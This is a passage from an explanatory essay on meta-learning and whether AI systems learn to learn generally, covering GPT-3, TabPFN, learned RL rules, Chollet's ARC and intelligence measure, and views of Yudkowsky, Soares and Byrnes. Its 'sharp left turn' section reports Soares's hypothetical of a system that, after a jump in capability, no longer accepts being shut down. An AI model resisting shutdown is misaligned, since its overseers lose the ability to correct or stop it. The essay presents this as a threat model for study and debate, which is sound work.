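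GPT-3 gave the view its first large-scale support in language models. Brown and colleagues tested models of different sizes on 42 benchmarks, with and without worked examples in the input. As the models grew, accuracy rose steadily without examples (zero-shot) and faster with several examples (few-shot). The largest model, with 175 billion weights, therefore gained more from the examples than the small ones did. Brown and colleagues concluded that larger models are better at in-context learning.

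Examples sometimes helped only a little. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, GPT-3 scored 81.5 out of 100 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. It could already do most of what the test required before it saw an example. On some other tasks, it did poorly even with examples.

All the models trained on the same mixture of text, so the comparison varied their size and not the breadth of their training. The result fits Gwern's claim that a network has to be large enough to hold a general learning procedure. But a larger model also stores more knowledge, and it may just be better at recognising from the examples which familiar task it faces.

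GPT-3 is long out of date, but the pattern it showed is now taught in textbooks. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) states that stronger models make better use of examples for new tasks, and illustrates this with translation from Inuktitut, which has comparatively little text online.

### A network that learned to learn from tables

It is hard to rule out that a test task appeared in a language model's training text. TabPFN avoids this problem because its training data is entirely artificial. Given a table in which some rows have a known outcome, it predicts the outcome for the rest. The table might be a hospital's records, with one row per patient and one column per measurement. For twenty years the best tools for this had been gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of yes-or-no questions and need new training for every table.

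In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained TabPFN on about 100 million synthetic tables.

1. Choose the size and difficulty of the table at random.
2. Draw a random network of causes and effects, in which some quantities influence others.
3. Choose a formula for each influence, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and add random noise.
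4. Feed random numbers in at the start of the network and let the effects spread through it, once for each row.
5. Pick some of the quantities as the columns and one as the outcome to predict.

The researchers then hid some of the outcomes and adjusted TabPFN's weights to improve its guesses. This training took two weeks on eight graphics processors. Given a new table, TabPFN reads the rows with and without known outcomes together and predicts the missing outcomes in a single pass, without changing its weights. Hollmann and colleagues describe this as approximating Bayesian prediction for the range of synthetic tables, which is consistent with the derivation in the previous section.

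They tested it on 57 real datasets, each with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. The strongest single competing method was CatBoost, a version of gradient-boosted trees. The scores below run from 0 for the worst method on each dataset to 1 for the best, so they compare the methods with each other and are not percentages of correct answers.

| Test | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting categories, standard settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
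| Predicting categories, tuned settings | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Predicting numbers, standard settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Predicting numbers, tuned settings | 0.968 | 0.875 |

With its standard settings, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds to predict categories and did better than rivals that had been tuned for four hours. The times are not quite comparable, because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the others did not, although Hollmann and colleagues say the others would not have benefited from one. TabPFN also matched CatBoost's standard version with half as many training rows, which is stronger evidence of skill-acquisition efficiency because that means getting more out of each example.

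TabPFN's training included no real tables, so it could not have memorised the answers. But the researchers chose the range of synthetic tables to resemble what they expected in practice, including missing values and irrelevant columns. TabPFN is therefore closer to the coin learner trained on every bias than to a system given wholly unfamiliar data. When Hollmann and colleagues trained it further on sine curves, it improved on other sine curves, and it improved more on those that were more similar to the training curves.

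They expect CatBoost and similar tools to remain better for larger tables and for numerical outcomes that change abruptly. TabPFN also makes predictions more slowly once a model is ready. On a table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns, it takes about 0.2 seconds to make a prediction for one new row, while CatBoost takes 0.0002 seconds.

Newer versions have raised the size limits. Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, recommends TabPFN-2.5 for up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns, and advertises a version for 10 million rows. Macinchem's blog post *TabPFN 3 technical report* (2026) repeats the claim from the company's report that TabPFN-3 beats all other models on TabArena, a standard benchmark.

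The advantage may not hold in every field. One 2026 comparison in medicine found what its title states, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*. If older methods match the new ones on patient data, then what TabPFN learned from synthetic tables helps less there than the average benchmark score suggests.

### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

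TabPFN combines a learning method with built-in expectations about what tables look like. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to learn something closer to a pure learning method. Researchers have traditionally designed the update rules for reinforcement learning by hand. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) still called it an open question whether a computer could discover alternatives to the field's basic concepts.

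The 2025 system began with a large population of agents, each playing its own game. They all shared one network, the meta-network, which took in an agent's predictions and rewards and determined the loss that the agent was trained to reduce. The meta-network started with random weights, so the losses it produced were useless at first. The outer loop measured how well the agents performed after training on those losses and adjusted the meta-network to improve their performance. Over time, the meta-network became an effective update rule, which the researchers then fixed and used to train new agents from scratch.

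They called the first rule Disco57, after the 57 Atari games it was trained on. They tested it on Procgen and on DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. It had not been trained on either. They then added both to the training games to produce a second rule, Disco103, and tested the two rules on three other games: Crafter, where players gather resources to survive; NetHack, a complicated dungeon game; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

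According to DeepMind's researchers, the discovered rules beat or rivalled the best existing ones on several benchmarks and worked well in games with very different images and controls. The rules also worked for agents much larger than those used to discover them. Their performance improved as the researchers increased the number, diversity and complexity of the training games.

In one respect, this is stronger evidence for the broad-training view than TabPFN is, because what carries over must be largely a way of learning. The rule works from predictions and rewards, so it can store little about what a particular game looks like, and each new agent still has to learn its game from the beginning. But the added games were harder as well as more varied, and the rule trained on more experience, so variety alone may not explain the improvement.

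It is also unclear whether this approach is better than other ways of learning a rule. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a severe lack of comparisons between the methods.

### Meta-learning as a model of the human mind

If broad experience produces efficient learners, it might also explain how people learn. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* proposes a research programme based on this idea. In its running example, a biologist has found three insects of a new species, 16, 12 and 15 cm long, and wants to predict the length of the next one.

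A traditional Bayesian model needs a researcher to supply the background assumptions. Suppose that the average lengths of insect species centre on 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals within a species vary around their average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The best estimate of the new species' average is then

$$\frac{10/3^2 + (16+12+15)/2^2}{1/3^2 + 3/2^2} \approx 13.8 \text{ cm}.$$

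This estimate is a little below the 14.3 cm average of the three insects, because most species are smaller. Researchers train a meta-learned model on the lengths of insects from many species, and it learns how far to adjust its estimate without being given such a formula.

The article gives four arguments for building models this way. Meta-learning can work where the exact Bayesian calculation would take too long, and where nobody can write the problem down in Bayesian terms. Researchers can also make the learned procedure simpler or more complex to reflect the limits of human thinking, and can design the network to reflect what they know about the brain. The article cites studies in which such models reproduced human biases in reasoning about probability and the shortcuts people use to make decisions.

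According to the article, a meta-learned model can capture any behaviour that a Bayesian model can. One objection is that if a sufficiently flexible network can imitate almost any pattern of learning, a good match with human behaviour is weak evidence that people acquired the pattern in the same way. Researchers also still have to choose the training tasks, and those choices determine much of what the Bayesian assumptions used to specify.

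*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* raises a further objection. In its experiment, people and meta-trained networks uncovered tiles on a 7 × 7 board, gaining points for red tiles and losing them for blue ones. Some boards followed an abstract rule. Others came from a different process but had closely matching statistics, such as how often neighbouring tiles shared a colour. People did better on the boards with a rule, while the networks typically did better on the others. Practice on many boards had made the networks good at the task without leading them to use abstract rules as people did. This difference matters beyond psychology because someone who has understood a rule can apply it to a board with quite different statistics.

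### What the view predicts

If broad training makes a learner efficient, then training on more kinds of task should help it learn tasks unlike any of them from fewer examples, even when the total amount of training stays the same. Suppose two identical networks each train on a million examples, one on ten kinds of task and the other on ten thousand. The first may well learn its own ten kinds faster, as the narrow coin learner did. But on a kind of task new to both, the second should need fewer examples to reach the same accuracy, and a third network trained on a million kinds should need fewer still.

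## The case that learned efficiency is one more acquired skill

A network may need few examples of a new task because its earlier training already taught it most of what the task requires. If learned efficiency is one more acquired skill, a network trained on ten thousand kinds of task will learn a new kind quickly only if its training covered something similar. Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019) provides the fullest basis for this view, and it expresses the difference between having a skill and acquiring one as a formula.

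### How developers buy skill

Chollet says developers can "buy" skill for a system by giving it extra data or built-in knowledge. His example is a lookup table for a video game, in which developers store the right move for each of a very large number of recorded situations. When the game reaches a situation that isn't in the table, the program plays the move stored for the most similar situation that is. With enough recordings, this works for any game that can supply unlimited data. But the program's ability to generalise never improves, because it depends entirely on how the program measures similarity. Extra recordings only make it less likely that the program will have to generalise.

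OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet compares such systems to a program that an engineer writes to solve one puzzle. The engineer could have solved many other puzzles, but the program contains only that one solution. Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on.

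He also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a familiar task, such as new levels of CoinRun, one of the games Gwern used as evidence for broad training. Broad generalisation means handling unforeseen situations across a whole category of tasks, such as making coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. A fair test of broad or extreme generalisation must use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, because developers can otherwise prepare the system for them.

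### The formal definition

The formula measures information by the length of computer programs. $H(s)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $s$, and $H(s \mid t)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $s$ when given $t$ as input. For a given task, $S$ is the shortest program that performs well enough, $I_0$ is the learning system before it starts on the task, and $S_{\text{train}}$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. The definition has four parts.

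- The scope is the set of tasks that the system can learn well enough and that we place some value on.
- The priors are the share of the solution that the system starts with: $P = \dfrac{H(S) - H(S \mid I_0)}{H(S)}$.
- The experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, added up over the steps: $E = \dfrac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \big[H(S \mid I_t) - H(S \mid I_t, d_t)\big]$, where $I_t$ is the system at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the data it receives then.
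- The generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing from the starting system and the best training-time program together: $G = \dfrac{H(S \mid S_{\text{train}}, I_0)}{H(S)}$.

Chollet illustrates the last part with points on a line. In his example, −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true. One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero", but it gets the next point wrong, because −0.1 is labelled true. A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. A task is difficult to generalise on when, as here, the simplest rule that fits past examples fails on new ones.

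Intelligence is then the average over the tasks $T$ in the scope of

$$w_T \sum_C p_C \, \frac{G}{P + E},$$

where $w_T$ is the value placed on reaching the required skill and $p_C$ is the probability of each course of training $C$ that leads there. A system scores highly if it learns difficult tasks while starting with little relevant knowledge and receiving little relevant information.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The first starts with 100 relevant bits and takes in 300 more from examples. If its generalisation difficulty is 0.6, its ratio is $0.6/(0.1+0.3) = 1.5$. The second starts with 800 relevant bits and takes in 100 more. Its starting state lacks only 200 bits of the solution, so its generalisation difficulty is at most 0.2 and its ratio is at most $0.2/(0.8+0.1) \approx 0.22$. The second system took in a third as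 much information from examples, but its ratio is at most about a seventh of the first's. Built-in knowledge lowers the ratio by both raising the denominator and reducing the generalisation difficulty.

No program can calculate $H$ for every case, so researchers cannot apply this formula directly to a language model. Chollet suggests using computable approximations and recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge.

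### Where outer training belongs in the formula

The formula treats each task as a fresh start. To apply it to meta-training, we have to decide what counts as the system, but outer training adds to the denominator either way. If the system includes the outer loop, everything relevant that it took in across the training tasks is experience. In the slot-machine experiment of Wang and colleagues, that would include what the network learned from two million pulls. If the system is only the trained network, the outer loop finished before the system's starting point, and its results are priors that the developers put there.

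However, the amounts may differ. Priors can't exceed 1, because a system can't start with more than the whole solution, but experience has no upper limit, because the formula counts information again if a slow learner failed to absorb it the first time.

Chollet also defines a skill program, the fixed program that a learning system produces for one task. It may have working memory and adapt to new situations within that task. A meta-trained network with frozen weights and changing activations fits this description closely if we take its single task to be "learn any slot machine of this kind". Learned efficiency can then be called one more skill, because the outer loop did the learning and the network's quick adaptation is the product, just as a chess program is the product of its engineers' work.

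But the formula counts only information that bears on the task, so a million training examples don't count as a million units of experience. Long outer training therefore lowers a system's score a great deal on tasks that resemble the training tasks, but very little on other tasks. A network that used ten examples to learn a task unlike any in its training would score well however long its developers had trained it.

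### When outer training pays for itself

We can also just count examples. Suppose outer training uses 1,000,000 of them and reduces the number needed for each new task from 1,000 to 10. After $n$ new tasks, the meta-trained system has used $1{,}000{,}000 + 10n$ examples and an untrained one has used $1{,}000n$. The totals are equal when

$$n = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000 - 10} \approx 1{,}010.$$

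| New tasks | Total with meta-training | Total without | Average per task with meta-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,100 | 10,000 | 100,010 |
| 1,000 | 1,010,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,010 |
| 1,011 | 1,010,110 | 1,011,000 | 999 |
| 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 20 |

The outer training is an enormous waste for someone with one problem to solve, but when a model has millions of users, it soon becomes a small part of the resources used for each task. Chollet's formula does not divide the training among tasks in this way. It counts knowledge that helps with a task in full for that task, however many other tasks the knowledge also helps with.

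The calculation assumes that every new task needs only 10 examples. If one new task in ten resembles the training tasks and the rest still need 1,000 examples, the average saving falls from 990 to 99 examples per task, and the break-even point rises to about 10,100 tasks. Meta-training can also leave a system with a bias that slows its learning on unfamiliar tasks. If the unfamiliar tasks need 1,200 examples each, the average saving is $0.1 \times 990 - 0.9 \times 200 = -81$, and no number of new tasks makes up for the outer training.

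Resemblance to earlier tasks also affects how much information the ten examples must supply. Ten yes-or-no labels carry at most 10 bits, enough to pick out one of 1,024 possibilities. A network that already contained the solutions to a thousand tasks could use ten labels to find the right one. Ten labels cannot specify a 1,000-bit solution on their own, so if ten are enough, the rest of the information must come from the learner's starting state or from the inputs. The same applies to a person who learns from ten examples. Fast learning always depends on what the learner already has, which may be a store of finished solutions or a set of assumptions that suits many new tasks.

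### Every learner favours some tasks

The no-free-lunch theorem, versions of which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, gives a mathematical reason to think that no learner is efficient at everything. In the first section's example, the invented words *tovak* and *remik* were red, *blont* and *dasit* were blue, and the question was the colour of *lunet*. There are 32 ways to colour five words red or blue, and the four examples rule out all but two, one with *lunet* blue and one with it red. If all 32 colourings are equally likely, a learner that looks at word endings will be right half the time, and so will one that always answers "red".

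The same is true for any number of words and any method of learning. Averaged over every possible colouring, all learners do equally well on words they haven't seen. Meta-training that improves a network's guesses on some colourings must make them worse on others. In this sense, training can make a network efficient at learning some set of tasks, but not at learning in general.

The theorem supports the acquired-skill view less than it may seem to. Chollet points out that it gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, while our universe presents only an orderly selection of them. Almost all possible colourings of a dictionary follow no pattern, and nobody needs to learn them. A network could be efficient on every task people care about without contradicting the theorem.

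The theorem also applies to people. As Chollet notes, people can find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points by looking at them. When the goal is the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They solve shape-fitting puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. Human efficiency is also relative to a set of tasks, so the theorem gives no reason to expect learned efficiency to be narrower than the kind people are born with.

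### Fast learners with narrow limits

In *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, Neil Rabinowitz compared ordinary networks, which learned one problem slowly by gradient descent, with LSTMs meta-trained on many problems of the same type. After meta-training, the LSTMs learned new problems through changes in their activations.

In one experiment, networks had to learn a linear function, which turns one list of numbers into another by weighting and adding them. Such a function can be split into independent components, some of which affect the output more strongly than others. The meta-trained network needed roughly a thousandth as many examples as the ordinary one. It also learned all the components at about the same time, whereas the ordinary network learned the strong ones first and the weak ones much later.

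Another experiment used curves made from five waves of different frequencies. The ordinary network learned the low-frequency waves before the high-frequency ones, while the meta-trained network again learned them almost together. In the last experiment, the networks played a game with five situations and five possible actions. Each situation had its own correct action, which paid out 80% of the time, while the others paid out 20%. When the ordinary network found a good action in one situation, it tended to repeat that action in the others and stopped exploring. The table shows the time each network took to learn the slower part of a problem, divided by the time it took to learn the faster part.

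| Parts compared | Ordinary network | Meta-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| A component one-fiftieth as strong as another | 9 | 1.05 |
| The fastest wave and the slowest | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| The last situation learned and the first | about 400 | 4.3 |

The meta-trained networks learned this way because of their training, not their design. An LSTM of the same kind, trained on a single linear function, learned in the same staggered order as the ordinary network. For the linear functions and the waves, Rabinowitz also calculated that an ideal Bayesian learner would learn all the parts together. Meta-training had given the networks expectations about what the problems would contain, and these expectations made their learning fast.

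The same expectations limited what the networks could learn. The meta-trained network increasingly underestimated components of a linear function that were stronger than about 95% of those in training. When Rabinowitz used stronger components in the outer training, the limit rose to match. Unusually weak components caused no difficulty. The limit was much sharper for waves, where a network meta-trained only on the third, fourth and fifth frequencies did not fit any others at all. The coin learner had a similar limit, since it could never forecast heads with a probability above 0.8.

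The functions that the meta-trained network failed to learn contained strong components, which an ordinary network learns fastest. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* describes this limitation to particular tasks as a well-known drawback of meta-training, along with its expense.

Rabinowitz also tracked how the fast learners developed. The outer loop was as slow as ordinary training and often followed the same order. Early in outer training, the LSTM could quickly learn the low-frequency waves of a new curve, but it needed many more outer steps before it could quickly learn the high-frequency ones. In the game, it had to overcome the same interference between situations that delayed the ordinary network. With linear functions, the order was reversed, and the ability to learn weak components came first.

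Each of these networks was small and had trained on a single family of problems. The experiments are therefore good evidence about narrow outer training, but Gwern and Clune's claim is about training on an enormous variety of tasks. Broad training might remove such limits or only extend them.

### Chollet's later statements

Chollet published his definition with ARC, a collection of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own rule and shows about three examples of it. In a 2024 podcast interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a language model that scored 80% on ARC would be on course for general intelligence. Chollet replied that it would depend on how the model reached that score. If its developers had trained it on millions of similar puzzles, he would still call the result memorisation.

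Patel mentioned Jack Cole's system, which had scored 35%. Chollet answered that it had trained on millions of generated puzzles, and then further on each test puzzle. Without this last step, he said, it would have scored only 1 or 2%, while a five-year-old with no practice could score above 50%. If the figures are right, the model had practiced on millions of puzzles without learning how to learn a new one just by reading its examples. But it was a small model, with 240 million weights, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

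Patel argued that training larger models on more text does let them learn efficiently. His example was Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers after Google put a grammar book and dictionary for it into the model's input. Patel said the language was not in the training data, and he doubted that he himself could learn to form Spanish sentences from a dictionary. However, the model had trained on a great deal of translation and on many other languages. The example could support either view, because it is unclear how much of the solution was already in the weights.

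Chollet also said he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the spot to tasks that are truly new relative to its training data. His assessment has since shifted somewhat. In a remark quoted by Willison (2025), he said that a system that passes the original ARC shows something that "isn't pure memorized skill", though passing is little evidence of how intelligent the system is. That same year, in the abstract of his conference talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), he still maintained that large-scale pretraining had reached a plateau on true generalisation.

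In March 2026 the foundation behind ARC released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The best models scored below 1%. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that Chollet said rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards general intelligence. The improvement came within six months, when GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Defenders of the acquired-skill view can no longer point to low scores on these games and would have to show that the model's training covered something very similar.

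### Evolution as an outer loop

Evolution is the outer loop behind human learning, so if a network's meta-training counts against it, evolution should presumably count against a child. Patel made a similar point in the interview, noting that our ancestors had learned to recognise physical and spatial patterns over billions of years, while language models had only just begun to train on images.

Chollet does count part of this inheritance. He thinks people are born with some basic knowledge of objects, other agents, small numbers and geometry, and he designed ARC so that machines can be given the same knowledge for a fair comparison. He doesn't count inherited assumptions about how to learn, such as the expectation that events have causes. But an outer loop can also give a network assumptions about how to learn. If we don't count the ones from evolution, we shouldn't count these either, and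 the mere fact that a network's efficiency came from training is no objection to it. We then need to ask how much of what the network acquired from the outer loop is a way of learning and how much is knowledge of particular tasks.

He gives a reason to think the proportions differ. Genes accumulate information very slowly, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. The human genome has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes for the whole body. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The genome has too little room for solutions to many particular tasks, but a language model has enough. Even so, a network with room for many solutions may still learn a general method.

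In the interview with Patel, Chollet also said that evolution produced general learners because the human environment kept changing in ways that no fixed program could handle. If it had been as predictable as the environment of many insects, evolution would have given us a fixed program too, like the behaviour encoded in their genes. This is close to Gwern's argument for broad training, in which the variety of internet text makes learning easier than memorising. Both accept that an outer loop can produce a general learner when its tasks are varied enough, but they disagree about whether training on text is varied enough. Chollet thinks it can't be, because millions of training tasks are still a negligible share of the tasks that a changing world can present.

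Researchers who compare machine and human efficiency therefore have to decide whether pretraining corresponds to a human lifetime or to evolution, and neither fits well. If it corresponds to a lifetime, language models look very inefficient, since a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the text. If it corresponds to evolution, only the examples in the prompt count, and the models can look very efficient. But pretraining does the work of both. It starts from random weights, unlike a newborn's brain, so it has to produce whatever general expectations a child inherits. It also teaches facts about history and programming languages, which are not in any genome. Counting all the pretraining data therefore overstates how much a model needs in order to learn how to learn, while counting none of it leaves out the data that taught the model those facts.

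People also need far more practice than a comparison based on ten examples suggests. Patel observed that nobody learns mathematics from a list of axioms, and that pupils spend years on drills before they can pick up a new technique quickly. Chollet agreed that reasoning needs stored knowledge. An adult therefore learns quickly partly because of earlier learning within the same life, which makes it harder to treat a person's lifetime as a single inner loop.

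### Skills that produce other skills

Another reply is that learning to learn is a different kind of skill from chess or spelling. Practising chess makes someone better at chess, whereas a skill of acquiring skills makes its owner better at things the training never included. Chollet allows for this when he writes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks.

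Chollet's lookup table example also allows for the possibility that training can improve how well a program generalises. More recordings did not help the table generalise, because its measure of similarity stayed the same. Matching Networks also label a new image by comparing it with stored examples, but their outer loop trains the measure of similarity. This kind of meta-training improves the part that, in Chollet's example, determines how well the program generalises.

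Even so, almost anything can be described as a skill of acquiring skills. A calculator has in a sense acquired the skill of adding 7 once someone has keyed in a 7. Harlow's monkeys acquired a new skill with each pair of objects, but a single rule produced all of those skills. The coin learner trained on two biases can learn to predict a new coin, but only if the coin has one of those two biases. None of these is a general learner. A good student differs from them by being able to acquire skills that are less like one another and less like the training.

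The reply therefore refutes the claim that a meta-trained network is no different from a chess program. But supporters of the acquired-skill view deny that the network's efficiency extends beyond the tasks it trained on, and the reply does not show that it does.

### Who paid, and what the system can learn next

Most people who use a learning system don't care how much training it needed. A doctor with records of 200 patients wants to know whether TabPFN will make good predictions from them, and the 100 million synthetic tables it trained on are irrelevant to that question. Patel took the argument further and asked why a system's tasks need to be new at all, since if developers can train a model on everything, it will be able to do everything, whether or not anyone calls this intelligence.

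Chollet's answer was that nobody can train a system on everything in advance, because the world keeps changing. How a system acquired a skill is therefore useful evidence. If the skill came from practice on similar tasks, we should expect it to fail on tasks that are different. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game when it used a harness, a surrounding program that people had written by hand with known games in mind, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. From the first score alone, we would have badly overestimated what the system could learn next. That skill came from people's programming, though, and an outer loop might produce something that transfers better.

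Part of the dispute is about words. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of general intelligence by what they measure, such as performance, economic value or efficiency in gaining skills. These are different quantities, so two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. Whether to call a network's fast learning a trait or a skill is also partly a choice of definition, and that choice doesn't change how many examples the network will need for its next task.

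### An observation that would separate the views

Many results fit both views. Supporters of either view would expect broad training to help when it includes a task closer to the new one, and would not be surprised if a network failed on a task extremely far from its training. To test which view is right, researchers need to compare a narrowly trained network with a broadly trained one on new tasks that are equally far from both networks' training tasks.

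Chollet supplies a way to define this distance. If $S_{\text{old}}$ stands for the solutions to all the training tasks and $S_{\text{new}}$ for the solution to the new one, the distance is

$$\frac{H(S_{\text{new}} \mid S_{\text{old}})}{H(S_{\text{new}})},$$

the share of the new solution that someone would still have to write if the old solutions were available. Using all the old solutions together matters because a new task may combine parts of several. Researchers can only estimate this quantity, and they can do so much more reliably with artificial tasks, where they know exactly what the training contained, than with internet text.

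One of the two networks described earlier was trained on ten kinds of task and the other on ten thousand, with a million examples each. An untrained copy might need, for example, 1,000 examples to learn the new task. If learned efficiency is one more acquired skill, both trained networks should need about the same number when the new task is equally distant from what each has learned, and that number should rise towards 1,000 or beyond as the distance grows. If broad training produces a general way of learning, the network trained on ten thousand kinds should need clearly fewer examples than the other, even when its earlier learning contains little of the new solution.

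## The case that a general ability to learn reaches new domains all at once

Both views so far hold that what a system can learn quickly depends on what its training covered, though they disagree about how far the ability extends beyond that. A third group of researchers expects this dependence to end. They think a few methods make a mind good at learning, and that these methods work in every domain. A system that acquires them should therefore get better at learning physics, business and psychology at the same time, even if its training hardly covered some of them.

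Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, expect ordinary training to find these methods. Steven Byrnes, who studies AI that would learn the way a brain does, thinks that today's language models lack them and that researchers have not yet discovered them. All three draw on the history of the human species, but their critics interpret it differently.

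### Few methods, many domains

In *AGI Ruin* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), Yudkowsky (2022) claims that complicated thinking machines work because of a "relatively simple core structure", not a collection of unrelated solutions to particular problems. He expects training to find this core because a bad way of forming beliefs leads to wrong predictions on many subjects, and correcting those predictions on any one subject pushes the system towards a better way.

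Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), compares a general ability to learn with arithmetic, where the same few rules apply whether people are pooling and dividing apples, coins or bricks. He describes good thinking as an attractor well, a state that can be reached from many starting points, and he expects systems with very different training to end up there.

*AGI Ruin* also gives the simpler example that nobody can build a system that is able to drive red cars but not blue ones, because every method that works for red cars works for blue ones too. This shows that an ability can extend past the cases someone had in mind. But red and blue cars have nearly everything in common, and it is much less clear how much physics has in common with psychology.

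*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) distinguishes the ability to learn from knowledge. The ability to learn would carry over to a new domain at once, but skill there would still take time and information to build. A superintelligent system, one that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every domain, might know nothing about cryptocurrency if its training never mentioned it. But it could spend a day reading and trying out code, and come away understanding the subject better than any expert.

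A simple formula makes the difference clearer. Suppose a system needs $n_d$ examples to reach a certain level of skill in domain $d$, where

$$n_d = \frac{r_d}{e_d}.$$

Here $r_d$ is how much the system still has to learn about domain $d$, and $e_d$ is how much it learns from each example. If learned efficiency is another skill like any other, $e_d$ rises only when training covers something similar to $d$. If Yudkowsky, Soares and Byrnes are right, most of $e_d$ comes from methods that all domains share. Improving those methods enough to double $e_d$ in two unrelated domains would cut the examples needed from 1,000 to 500 in one and from 6,000 to 3,000 in the other, without any new knowledge of either.

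### The sharp left turn

Soares expects that some team will eventually train a system that generalises well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that could therefore threaten the whole world. He calls the transition to such general ability the sharp left turn. The system would probably not need explicit training for its most impressive feats. He doesn't assume that it would first redesign itself, since humans far outperform other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

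The term also covers a claim about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* describes a scenario in which a system's capabilities generalise across many domains but its earlier alignment does not. Soares imagines a company that trains a system in games and simulations to follow instructions and to let people shut it down. After the turn, the system is much more capable but no longer accepts being shut down. His explanation is that many kinds of training push a system towards accurate thinking, while nothing pushes it as strongly towards its developers' goals.

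The claim about capabilities doesn't depend on the claim about alignment. A system could become a better learner in every domain at once and keep its goals. Quintin Pope, one of the main critics of the sharp left turn, expects alignment methods to carry over to more capable systems in most cases.

### Whether ordinary training finds the core

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an outer loop to produce the core if it runs long enough on hard enough problems, even if nobody understands the result. They point out that natural selection produced general intelligence without foresight. On this version of the view, developers could bring about the turn by scaling up methods they already use.

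Byrnes thinks they could not. He also believes in a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", but he thinks it is a learning algorithm that large language models lack and that more data, computing power or further training will not give them. He attributes their power almost entirely to imitating text that people wrote, which quickly brings a system up to existing human knowledge but may not take it much further. He contrasts them with children who grew up without a grammatical language and created one, such as Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained on no grammatical text would not do this.

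In an earlier essay, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes divides open-ended progress into producing ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even though they had received no new data. They can judge whether an idea makes sense before anyone has proved it, and people use the same kind of judgement in economics or military strategy.

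At the time, Byrnes thought that publicly available models could not do all three to any significant degree. A model could notice a mistake within a conversation, but it did not permanently learn the correction. Developers could train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, but most subjects have no such check. He acknowledged that unreleased models might already be developing the full ability.

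His evidence that the core exists is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units of similar structure, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections. A person learning to operate an unfamiliar kind of remote-controlled robot gets much better within a few hours, without needing a new brain design.

Neuroscientists and psychologists have long disagreed about this picture of the brain. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces the idea of a single learning algorithm to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple, uniform architecture. The rival view is that the brain is a messy collection of specialized, evolved mechanisms. Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, describes the human mind as packed with powerful "tricks, hacks, and heuristics". If he is right, there may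 be no small set of methods for a system to learn, and AI developers would have to reproduce or train for each trick separately.

Byrnes replies that even if the cortex is not uniform, the design of the whole brain has to fit into a small genome. At 750 megabytes, the genome is too small to store solutions to many particular tasks, but it has room for many learning methods, so its size doesn't show that the brain has only a few.

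Byrnes also guesses that once someone discovers the core, a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might then take up to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years of calendar time. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and little more to go far beyond it.

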